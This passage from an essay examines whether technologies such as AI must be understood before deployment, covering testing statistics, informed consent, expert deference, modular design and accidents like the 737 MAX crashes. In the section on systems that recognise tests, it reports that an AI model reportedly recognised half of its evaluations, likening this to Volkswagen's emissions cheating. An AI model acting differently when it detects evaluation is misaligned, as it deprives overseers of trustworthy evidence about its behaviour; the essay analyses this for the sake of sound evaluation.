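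Durán and Jongsma qualify their conclusion by saying that reliability gives doctors a reason to believe a result but not yet a reason to act on it. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the prediction but disagree about which risk is worth running, and explaining the algorithm wouldn't settle that either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against letting opaque algorithms act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

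### Better wheels, same understanding

There is also experimental evidence that people can improve technology they don't understand. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested the anthropological idea that tools such as bows and kayaks became so good because each generation copied what worked and kept small improvements, without anyone understanding why the tools worked.

The researchers built a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that could slide to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Its speed depended on two things. Weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, and weights placed off balance in the right direction gave it a better start. The best design had to trade one against the other. French university students each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the researchers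 paid them more for faster wheels. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would be. In effect, this tested how well they understood the design.

The wheels got much faster along the chains. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7, close to the maximum possible of about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. The first students scored 4.60 out of 10 on average and the fifth students scored 4.47, even though the fifth students had inherited better wheels. Random guessing would have scored about 3.3.

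The researchers then ran another 14 chains of five students, in which each student could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next. Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains scored slightly better. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that mentioned both of the factors that mattered. Fifteen got a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 got one about balance, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better, and the other worse, than students who had inherited no theory. They seem to have tried only the kinds of wheel that their theory recommended, and so never saw the effect of the other factor.

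This supports London's complaint about theories in medicine, because a plausible but partial theory can stop people from looking where they should. It also undermines any argument that people must understand a technology before they can make it work well. But it is weak evidence about dangerous technologies. When a wheel failed to roll down the track, the student only earned less on that attempt. The students learned within moments how well each design had worked, and they only had to care about speed. If one arrangement in ten thousand had caused an explosion, a chain of 25 attempts would almost certainly have missed it, and the students would have passed on their fast wheels without knowing about the danger.

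### Steam engines and farm animals

People have long worked like this outside the laboratory, which bears on Amodei's 2025 claim that AI developers' ignorance of how their creations work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, the French engineer who began the theory of heat engines, wrote that "their theory is very little understood" and that people were still improving them almost by chance. Physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850, when engineers had been building and selling steam engines for well over a century.

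Still, Newcomen understood his engine better than AI developers understand their models. He knew that cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder and left a partial vacuum, so that the air outside pushed the piston down. He could have told a customer what would happen if a valve stuck, whereas developers of a large neural network often can't say what would happen if they changed a particular part of it. He lacked a general theory of heat and work, which he would have needed to work out how efficient an engine could be. Steam engines are therefore a precedent for building without a theory, but not for building without design understanding.

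Plant and animal breeding is a better precedent. People had domesticated wheat and sheep by about 10,000 years ago, and dogs earlier still, by keeping seed from the plants that did well and breeding the animals that were easiest to live with. Nobody had even a rough idea of the laws of heredity until Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas in the 1860s. Breeders chose the parents and waited to see the results, somewhat as AI developers choose the training data. Amodei himself compares training a model to growing a plant: the gardener chooses the species, light and trellis, but nobody can predict the plant's exact shape. In a footnote he lists economies and the development of the human brain among other things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

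Taken literally, then, his claim is false, as his own comparison shows. A narrower claim may be true. No one has bred an animal that could write software or plan an attack on a company's computers, and a dangerous bull cannot copy itself overnight. Farmers' ignorance was tolerable because their mistakes mostly spread slowly and stayed local, which gave people time to respond.

The precedents also include many deaths. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and an explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people. By then the US Congress had already required inspectors to test steamboat boilers under pressure, demanding more evidence of performance rather than waiting for a theory. Over time, with better materials and inspection, this approach largely worked. But it relied on learning from disasters, and whether a society can tolerate learning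 that way depends on how large the disasters are.

### How much a clean record can prove

Proving that a technology performs reliably is much harder than it sounds when failures are rare. Suppose that a device has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, regardless of the results of other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To judge how high *p* could still be after such a record, testers usually find the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the 95% case of a formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For large *n*, this is very nearly 3/*n*.

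If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. With 3,000 patients the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. A side effect that strikes one patient in 5,000 could easily be missed in a trial of 3,000 and then harm about 200 people once a million are taking the drug. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance is that companies should use the same rule to assign a frequency to side effects found only after the drug is on sale, which can make a rare one look more common than it is.

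The numbers are far worse for a passenger aircraft. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends that target as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one copy.

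Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one copy of a system that just met this target would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

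Littlewood and Strigini also express the problem in a way that does not depend on the 5% convention. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only an even chance of surviving another thousand. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours already run without failure, so no practical amount of testing can support claims that extreme.

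Testers also can't solve this problem by finding and fixing faults as they go. The common faults turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply be as confident in the new version as they were in the old one. AI companies that retrain their models every few months probably face the same problem, since each new version may need its own record of performance.

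This arithmetic makes the previous section's argument from prediction precise, without assuming anything about hidden goals. It is a problem only for technologies whose failures are so harmful that even one in a billion hours is too many. Most technologies can tolerate more failures than that. If one of Sengupta's radio chips fails once in a million hours, somebody loses a phone call, and testing a few thousand chips for a few months would establish a rate that low.

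One way engineers have tried to get around this problem is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli observe that measuring how often versions fail together would again require an impossibly long test.

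Another option is to test in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computers now make much longer tests possible. But the tester must then trust the simulation and whatever decides which of its outputs count as failures. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much someone is willing to spend.

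A third way is to avoid needing such a reliable system. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, under the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and a plant had to have separate protection as well. By the rule of three, a tester could support a claim of that size with 30,000 trials without a failure, which is quite practical. This is probably the most honest response to the number of trials that stronger claims require, but it works only if a separate mechanism can contain the damage.

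The arithmetic shows that testing alone can't justify extreme confidence in a system, but it doesn't follow that an explanation of how the system works would justify it. A mathematical proof that a program is correct applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes how often people have wrongly concluded from expensive analyses that accidents were improbable enough to let a system operate.

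### When conditions change

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Severe cancers are common near a toxic factory, so the algorithm learns to favour a severe diagnosis in doubtful cases from that postcode. This is correct until the factory closes five years later. Once the extra risk has gone, the algorithm may send people for operations they don't need. These errors are hard to notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks much like one whose life the surgeon saved.

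In 1970, a new strain of fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Most of the country's hybrid maize shared a genetic trait that saved seed companies the labour of removing the plants' tassels by hand, and the same trait made the plants vulnerable to the new strain. The maize had performed well for years, but the success of millions of plants was poor evidence of safety, because they all had the same weakness and none had yet been exposed to the fungus.

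London would approve a system only for the conditions in which someone has tested it, and would keep checking it. That is good advice, but nobody can check everything all the time, so people have to know which changes matter. Unless a hospital knows that its algorithm relies on postcodes, it has no reason to test the algorithm again when a factory closes. Even a rough grasp of how a system works can therefore make testing much more effective.

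### Systems that recognise a test

Testing fails more badly when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference. Researchers exposed it by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

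Volkswagen's engineers understood their software, but that did not protect the public. With AI, the developers themselves may be misled. If a model can recognise half of its tests, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly could, then passing 3,000 tests provides at most 1,500 results that are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. That loss would be tolerable if testers knew which results to discard, but they may not. The tests that the model does not recognise may also be the least like the dangerous situations testers care about.

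Defenders of proven performance can reply that testers should do what the researchers did with the cars and measure behaviour in real use. Developers can disguise their tests, release a model to a few users first and monitor what it does. This is a good reply for a system whose early failures are small, and it requires no theory of how the system works. But if the first serious failure could be irreversible, monitoring might reveal the problem too late to correct it.

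## The case that the public must understand first

Developers who release a system to a few users and watch what happens are testing it on those users, and often on other people as well. A drone, for example, poses a risk to the person underneath it, who, unlike the person flying it, has not accepted that risk. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (Seskir, Umbrello and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it.

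Even if a technology's creators understood it completely, bystanders could still object that they never agreed to its risks. A surgeon who knows exactly what an operation will do and performs it perfectly still wrongs the patient by operating without consent. The lack of consent can be grounds for a claim of battery, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. By the same reasoning, knowing precisely how dangerous a chemical plant is doesn't give engineers the right to impose that danger on its neighbours. They have to ask the neighbours, who can't give a meaningful answer unless they understand what the plant could do to them.

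The basic argument for societal understanding is that the public should decide whether a technology is built, and people need to understand it to decide well. A company that thoroughly educated the neighbours about a plant and then built it over their objections would not have met this demand.

### Engineering as a social experiment

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of experimentation on society, because engineers work with incomplete knowledge and learn some of a product's effects only once people are using it. Researchers need informed consent from the people they experiment on, so Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers should need it too.

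Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug. Society would have required a decade of trials before anyone could sell the drug. It required nothing similar for the phone, although nobody knew what near-universal smartphone use would do. But a trial might not have helped much, because many effects of smartphones depend on nearly everyone having one, and a few hundred volunteers could not have reproduced that.

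In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) limits the idea to technologies that people have little experience of using. By his definition, Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and display, was an experiment, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A university textbook, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, treats even a new bridge as experimental to some degree. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. When van de Poel wrote, engineers had run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody had experience of storing the waste for the 10,000 years it may need.

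### Where the comparison with a patient breaks down

Patients and the neighbours of a chemical plant both know less than the experts, and both have to live with the result. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, separates estimating a risk from deciding whether it is worth taking. A doctor can estimate the chance that an operation will damage a singer's voice, but has no special authority on how much the singer should mind. Engineers likewise have no special authority on how much the neighbours should mind the risks of the plant.

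The comparison with medical consent fails when somebody refuses. A patient who refuses an operation avoids it, and other patients can still have it. But one resident's refusal of a nuclear power station either changes nothing or stops the project for everyone. If each of 10,000 residents had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore block almost every project that affects a whole town, including flood defences and sewage works, and would leave people exposed to dangers that they had not consented to either.

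Some risks do fit the medical model. Van de Poel points out that nanoparticles in sunscreen mostly endanger the person who wears it, and a clear label would let that person refuse. For collective risks, it may be impossible even to identify everyone who should be asked.

Martin and Schinzinger saw this difficulty and proposed a weaker kind of consent. Engineers would publish, in understandable form, the "information that a rational person would need", and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel objects that this rule may still be too strict if the group must be unanimous, and that if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is informed consent at all. The necessary information may also not exist. Researchers testing a drug usually know at least what kinds of harm are possible, but the makers of a radically new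 technology may not.

People also disagree more about the purpose of technology than about the purpose of medicine. Most patients want to be well, so a doctor seldom has to defend the aim of a treatment. Asveld describes opponents of masts for 3G mobile phones who thought the existing network was sufficient and dismissed the new masts as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". No estimate of the radiation could have answered that objection. Asking a yes-or-no question about a finished proposal is a poor way to consult people who wanted a different one or none at all. Asveld concludes that technology needs a wider debate than medicine, but that individuals should have less power to decide the outcome.

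Van de Poel replaces consent with sixteen conditions. He examined three codes for research on human subjects, traced nearly all their rules to four principles of medical ethics, and adapted the rules to technology:

- Seven conditions concern avoiding harm. They include using other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first, monitoring the technology, being able and willing to stop, and expanding its use gradually.
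- Two ask for a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.
- Four concern autonomy. The people affected are informed, a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and those affected can influence it and withdraw from it.
- Three concern justice. They call for protection of vulnerable people, a fair distribution of benefits and dangers, and harm that is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

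The right to withdraw brings back much of the old problem. Someone who gives up their smartphone still lives in a society where banks and employers expect them to have one. Van de Poel says stronger moral reasons can override any of his conditions, which makes the framework workable but leaves open how much the lack of a right to withdraw should count.

His conditions also give only limited support to the view that the public must understand *first*. They require that people be informed, which is less than understanding, and they allow a technology into use while its social effects are still unknown, as long as people can learn from the experience and change course. He does rule out experimenting on people without telling them or giving them a say.

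### Where the shoe pinches

The American philosopher John Dewey gave a reason for involving the people affected that does not depend on giving anyone a veto. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he observed that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts who make policy without consulting the people who live under it lack information they can't get elsewhere. Dewey also feared that such experts would become a class with private interests of their own. He expected citizens only to judge what the experts' research meant for their common concerns, not to do the research themselves. He thought better public discussion would enable them to make that judgment, but the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that they could.

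In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers that relied partly on a statistical model of their pupils' progress in tests. Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with good reviews, lost her job in 2011 after the model gave her a low score. According to Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Wysocki had noticed that many of her new pupils arrived with high scores from their previous school but struggled to read simple sentences. She suspected that someone at that school had corrected their answers. If so, an honest test at the end of her year would make it look as if she had taught them badly. The test's publisher had found an unusual number of erasures at the school, although this did not prove cheating. The model's designers could have understood every equation in it without knowing what Wysocki had noticed in her classroom.

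But she could see it only because the system was already in use. Nobody can say where a shoe pinches before trying it on, so Dewey's argument is weaker for technologies that do not exist yet, and also for harms that people can't feel. Workers who breathed asbestos dust often felt well for decades, and it took medical research to connect the dust with their cancers. Dewey regarded new policies as experiments, and his argument better supports giving the people affected a continuing say than requiring them to understand everything in advance.

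### Losing the ability to steer

A continuing say over a technology is of little use to people who can't tell what they might change. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) argues that this is normal in modern life, where each person understands one or a few things well and takes the rest on faith. Electronics makes the problem worse, because work that clerks once did in the open now happens inside sealed devices.

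Winner considers the objection that people can switch on a waste disposal unit without understanding electricity, and that not having to learn about it leaves them more time for living. He agrees that technology lets people do a great deal. But he thinks they have become passive in a more important way, because they have almost no influence over the design or operation of the systems they depend on.

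One of Winner's examples is Kaiser Wilhelm II, who seemed to have all the influence anyone could want. On 1 August 1914, after ordering the German army to mobilise, the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the army's movements had taken a year to plan. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who pointed to evidence that the army could have changed the plan. The Kaiser didn't know enough to tell whether the change was impossible or Moltke was just reluctant to make it.

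The example supports the case for societal understanding better than a story about a machine nobody understood, because Moltke's staff had made the plan and knew it thoroughly. Their knowledge gave them power over the man who nominally commanded them. When only the creators understand a system, everyone else has to accept their word about what is possible.

Winner compares technologies to laws, because both shape how people live, and complains that societies adopt technologies with almost no public debate. He suggests a general maxim that technologies should be "immediately intelligible to nonexperts", while admitting that his proposals sound utopian. Taken literally, the maxim would rule out MRI scanners and most medicines. It is more plausible if it requires only that people can understand what a technology does and how to change or stop it.

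He also proposes a method he calls epistemological Luddism. A group might agree to live without cars, television or telephones for a time and study what they missed before deciding whether to take them back. Society could come to understand a technology this way, but only one that people already have.

### What people are owed by way of explanation

Some philosophers ask for less than Winner did. They want institutions to explain the decisions they make with a technology, whether or not the public understands the technology in general.

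Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. She argues that he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent his interests to the people who have power over him, plan his life around their rules, and challenge their mistakes. People need this ability in institutions they can't reasonably avoid, whether public or private, though they can often do without it in a club they are free to leave.

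Vredenburgh uses IMPACT as one of her examples because teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had been fired. She thinks institutions owe people an account of the rules behind a decision and of what justifies those rules, and she wants experts to provide some explanations for free. It would have helped Wysocki a great deal to learn that the model treated the previous year's scores as accurate, and she would not have needed the model's mathematics.

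Vredenburgh bases this right on the interests of the person whom a decision affects. Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful also owe explanations to the political community as a whole. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Using power over people for good ends is not normally enough to make it permissible. Those who hold it must also keep within proper limits and have the right to exercise it.
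2. That right comes from the community, which authorises them to use power on certain terms.
3. The community can't enforce those terms unless its members are able to find out whether the powerful are keeping to them.
4. Someone who exercises power through a computer system must therefore be able to explain how they use it.

Lazar asks readers to imagine a state that does only justified things, but whose citizens cannot find out whether it is acting within its limits. He thinks such a state could hardly be legitimate. This challenges the view that proven performance is enough, because good results do not establish that anyone had the right to produce them. He applies the argument to COMPAS, secret software that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different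 definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

Lazar requires only that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine whether someone is using power properly, so not everyone has to study COMPAS. His argument concerns power over people, so it does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a radio chip's odd shape.

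Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. But a school district that can't explain a model can evaluate teachers another way, so the difficulty may be a reason to reject the model and keep the right to an explanation. That answer is less convincing in medicine, where giving up an opaque system could mean missing a cancer. Judging outcomes could also reveal that a model gets too many teachers in poor neighbourhoods fired, which no single teacher's explanation would show, though it could not show whether the model was wrong about Wysocki.

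### Functions before physics

If the public must understand a technology, Eline de Jong and De Haro think they mainly need to know what it can do. De Jong (2025) expands on this view in *Functional Understanding Of Quantum Technology Is Essential To The Ethical Debate*. She imagines a small blue device with two buttons, labelled "read" and "write". Nobody could say much about the ethics of such a device. Learning that it is a duplicator hardly helps, because it might duplicate anything. But if people learn that it reads the electronic data from a car key and writes them onto a new key, anyone can see why a family or a thief might want one. They can then begin to discuss who should be allowed to buy it, without knowing how a key stores its data.

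De Jong thinks that people who explain quantum technology to the public usually do the reverse. She cites studies which found that 81% of Dutch news articles on the subject explained the underlying physics and 70% of experts' TEDx talks explained at least one quantum phenomenon. A reader can finish such an article with a vague idea that particles can be in two states at once and no idea why the technology matters. It would be more useful to know that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in common use, so someone could record secret messages today and read them years later. That is enough for people to start debating who should have such a machine and how soon banks and hospitals should change their encryption.

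Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues had already moved in this direction. Their *Quantum Technologies and Society* (2021) recommends explaining quantum technologies through their applications and what these would mean for different groups. They point out that transistors also depend on quantum phenomena, yet nobody regards an ordinary computer as mysterious. They still want everyone to become familiar with terms such as "entanglement", though de Jong's argument suggests that most people could do without them.

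Her view implies that lay people must learn something before they can contribute usefully, but that they can learn it without a physics degree. It also implies that physicists do not qualify automatically. A physicist who understands entanglement may not know what a hospital uses encryption for, and would have to learn about that like anyone else.

Her claim is most convincing for debates about a technology's effects, which are her main concern. Sometimes, though, the ethical problem is how people make the technology. "Cells that can grow into any tissue in the body" is a good functional description of embryonic stem cells, but it leaves out the destruction of embryos, which many opponents object to.

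Lay people also depend on someone else to tell them accurately what a technology can do. It makes a large difference whether the key duplicator has to touch a key or can read it through a coat pocket. Anyone can understand the answer, but it will probably have to come from an engineer.

### When the makers have no list

The engineer may not have the answer either. Winner quotes a reply to Samuel in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that programmers may set up an evolving system without knowing its limits.

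Language models have made this a practical problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, already available to the public. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy on one set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone who had tested the model in the ordinary way would have concluded that it was bad at such problems.

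De Jong's first consequence, that experts do not qualify automatically, still holds here, and in fact nobody fully qualifies. The second is in doubt, because lay people can no longer reach the required understanding just by asking what the technology does. Its makers can't give them a complete answer. Functional understanding is also harder to separate from design understanding, since listing everything a model can do might require knowledge of how it works, which the public was supposed to be able to do without.

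De Jong could reply that ethical debate has always included "what if" questions. People can ask what should happen if a model can write computer viruses, without knowing whether it can. That is reasonable for a few specific dangers, but if the list of dangers is open-ended, the debate could easily become the kind of speculation she hopes functional understanding will prevent.

The public can understand that the list is incomplete. People can then debate on what terms anyone may release a device that might turn out to copy almost anything, rather than whether anyone should sell a device that copies car keys. Van de Poel's conditions suit this debate better than de Jong's approach, because several of them require little knowledge of what will happen. A company can expand access gradually, watch for abilities it did not expect, and shut down a model that runs on its own computers. If it publishes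 the model's weights so that anyone can run a copy, it can't take them back, and people can see why that matters without knowing anything about neural networks.

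## The case for dividing understanding among experts, regulators and users

Citizens could perhaps learn enough to debate the release of one AI model, but they would then have to do the same for gene therapies, power stations, encryption and every other technology that affects them. Lippmann, who doubted Dewey's hopes for public discussion, thought this was impossible. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent" citizen, who has a sound opinion on every public question. He had never met such a person, and he couldn't keep up with what democratic theory expected of him even though he spent most of his time watching public affairs.

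Lippmann still thought that some people needed to understand these questions. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he had proposed that independent bodies of experts gather the facts and report them to the officials who had to act. Ordinary people would step in mainly when the officials could not settle a dispute. They would judge it by signs visible from outside, such as which side refuses to let anyone examine its claims.

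On this view, no person or group needs to understand the whole technology, as long as those who understand its parts are trustworthy and can reach one another. Dewey's fear that experts would come to serve themselves is about whether they can be trusted.

### Knowing through other people

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave this view a theory of knowledge. He admitted to believing all sorts of things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have looked into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

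1. People have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has the evidence for it.
2. Nobody has the time or ability to gather the evidence for everything they need to believe.
3. People who tried to do so would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than people who relied on experts.
4. It is therefore often more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself.

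On Hardwig's account, a layperson's reasons for believing a claim concern the expert rather than the claim itself. A patient who learns that a cardiologist has studied their heartbeat gains a reason to believe the diagnosis, but the case for the diagnosis is no stronger than before. Hardwig therefore requires every chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence, even if one person trusts a second because a third vouches for the second.

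Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then sifted more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the report. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knower in such cases is the whole community. An aircraft manufacturer may likewise understand how to build a jet even if no single employee does.

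But trusting experts gives people knowledge more easily than understanding. Hardwig could learn from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle and still have no idea what a quark is. Similarly, someone who rightly trusts the engineers of a nuclear reactor can't answer "what if" questions about it. Dividing the work can be enough if a group must understand a technology, but not if each member of the public must.

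Hardwig also goes too far when he says that lay people may raise objections but only experts can judge them. Sarah Wysocki, the Washington teacher who lost her job, knew something about her pupils that the designers of the scoring model did not. Hardwig's argument also covers only claims for which there is evidence, not judgments about whether a risk is worth taking.

### Judging the experts

Someone who can't follow an expert's reasoning may also be unable to tell a good expert from a bad one. Hardwig's answer is to ask other experts, as patients do when they ask several doctors about a specialist. He accepts that lay people can reasonably refuse to defer to experts who are biased, lying or covering for colleagues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, develops this into a set of criteria that people with an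 ordinary education can apply:

- Expertise. Anderson ranks speakers on eight levels, from lay people to the leaders of a field. A scientist who regularly publishes on a subject counts for much more than one with a doctorate in something else.
- Honesty. Warning signs include payment from someone with a stake in the answer, faked data, and quotations out of context.
- Responsibility. Trustworthy experts share their data and methods, submit their work to other experts, and answer objections.
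- Consensus. Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies show whether the trustworthy experts agree.

People who don't know which side is right can still judge whether someone answers objections. In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says there are no fossils of creatures midway between two species. A palaeontologist responds by listing a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the critic merely repeats the claim, any listener can tell that the critic hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

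Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using only a simple web search. Through Wikipedia she found a survey of scientific papers in which 75% accepted that people were warming the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Many Americans still doubted it, so being able to judge experts is evidently not enough to make people do it. She blames their doubt on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values.

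Climate science is also a favourable case, because thousands of researchers in many countries study it and publish their results. But the only people who know how a new commercial product works may be employees of the company that sells it. By Anderson's criteria, their pay makes them less credible, and trade secrecy may prevent anyone else from checking what they say. She advises lay people to suspend judgment where experts have not yet reached a consensus, but a regulator still has to approve or refuse an application.

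### Modules and their promises

Engineers can rely on each other with less faith when they divide a system into parts, called modules, and write down what each part must do for the others. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that a good division makes a system more flexible, easier to understand and quicker to develop. Separate teams can work with little consultation, and a newcomer can study one module at a time.

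How much people gain from dividing understanding depends on how they divide it. Parnas's example was an indexing program that reads lines of text, produces a version of each line starting from each of its words, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. Programmers would usually have made each step a module. Every team then needed to know exactly how the computer stored the lines, and a change to the storage meant rewriting every module. Parnas instead used each module to hide a design decision. One module stored the lines, and the other teams knew only how to request a word from it. Its makers could change the storage method completely without telling anyone, as long as requests still returned the right words.

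A specification is better than a doctor's reputation in one respect, because one team can test whether another team's module meets it. But it covers only what its writers thought would matter. Every module can meet its specification while the whole system does something nobody wanted, as happened with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to fail eventually. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. They are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people have hardly any chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are common.

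His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. While cooling water escaped through the valve, they cut back the emergency supply because they thought the reactor had too much water. The people responsible for the pumps, the valve and the light could each have explained their own part, but the accident arose from how the parts combined.

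Perrow thought that no way of organising people would fully solve the problem, because staff on the spot must be free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, yet must strictly follow a central plan when the system is tightly coupled. His theory is hard to refute because a plant that has never had an accident might still have one eventually. Commercial flying also involves complicated machines and little slack, and it has become much safer since he wrote, partly because airlines, manufacturers and regulators share what they learn from accidents. It was therefore extraordinary for a new airliner model to have two crashes within five months.

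### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX as safe in March 2017.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up too far. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

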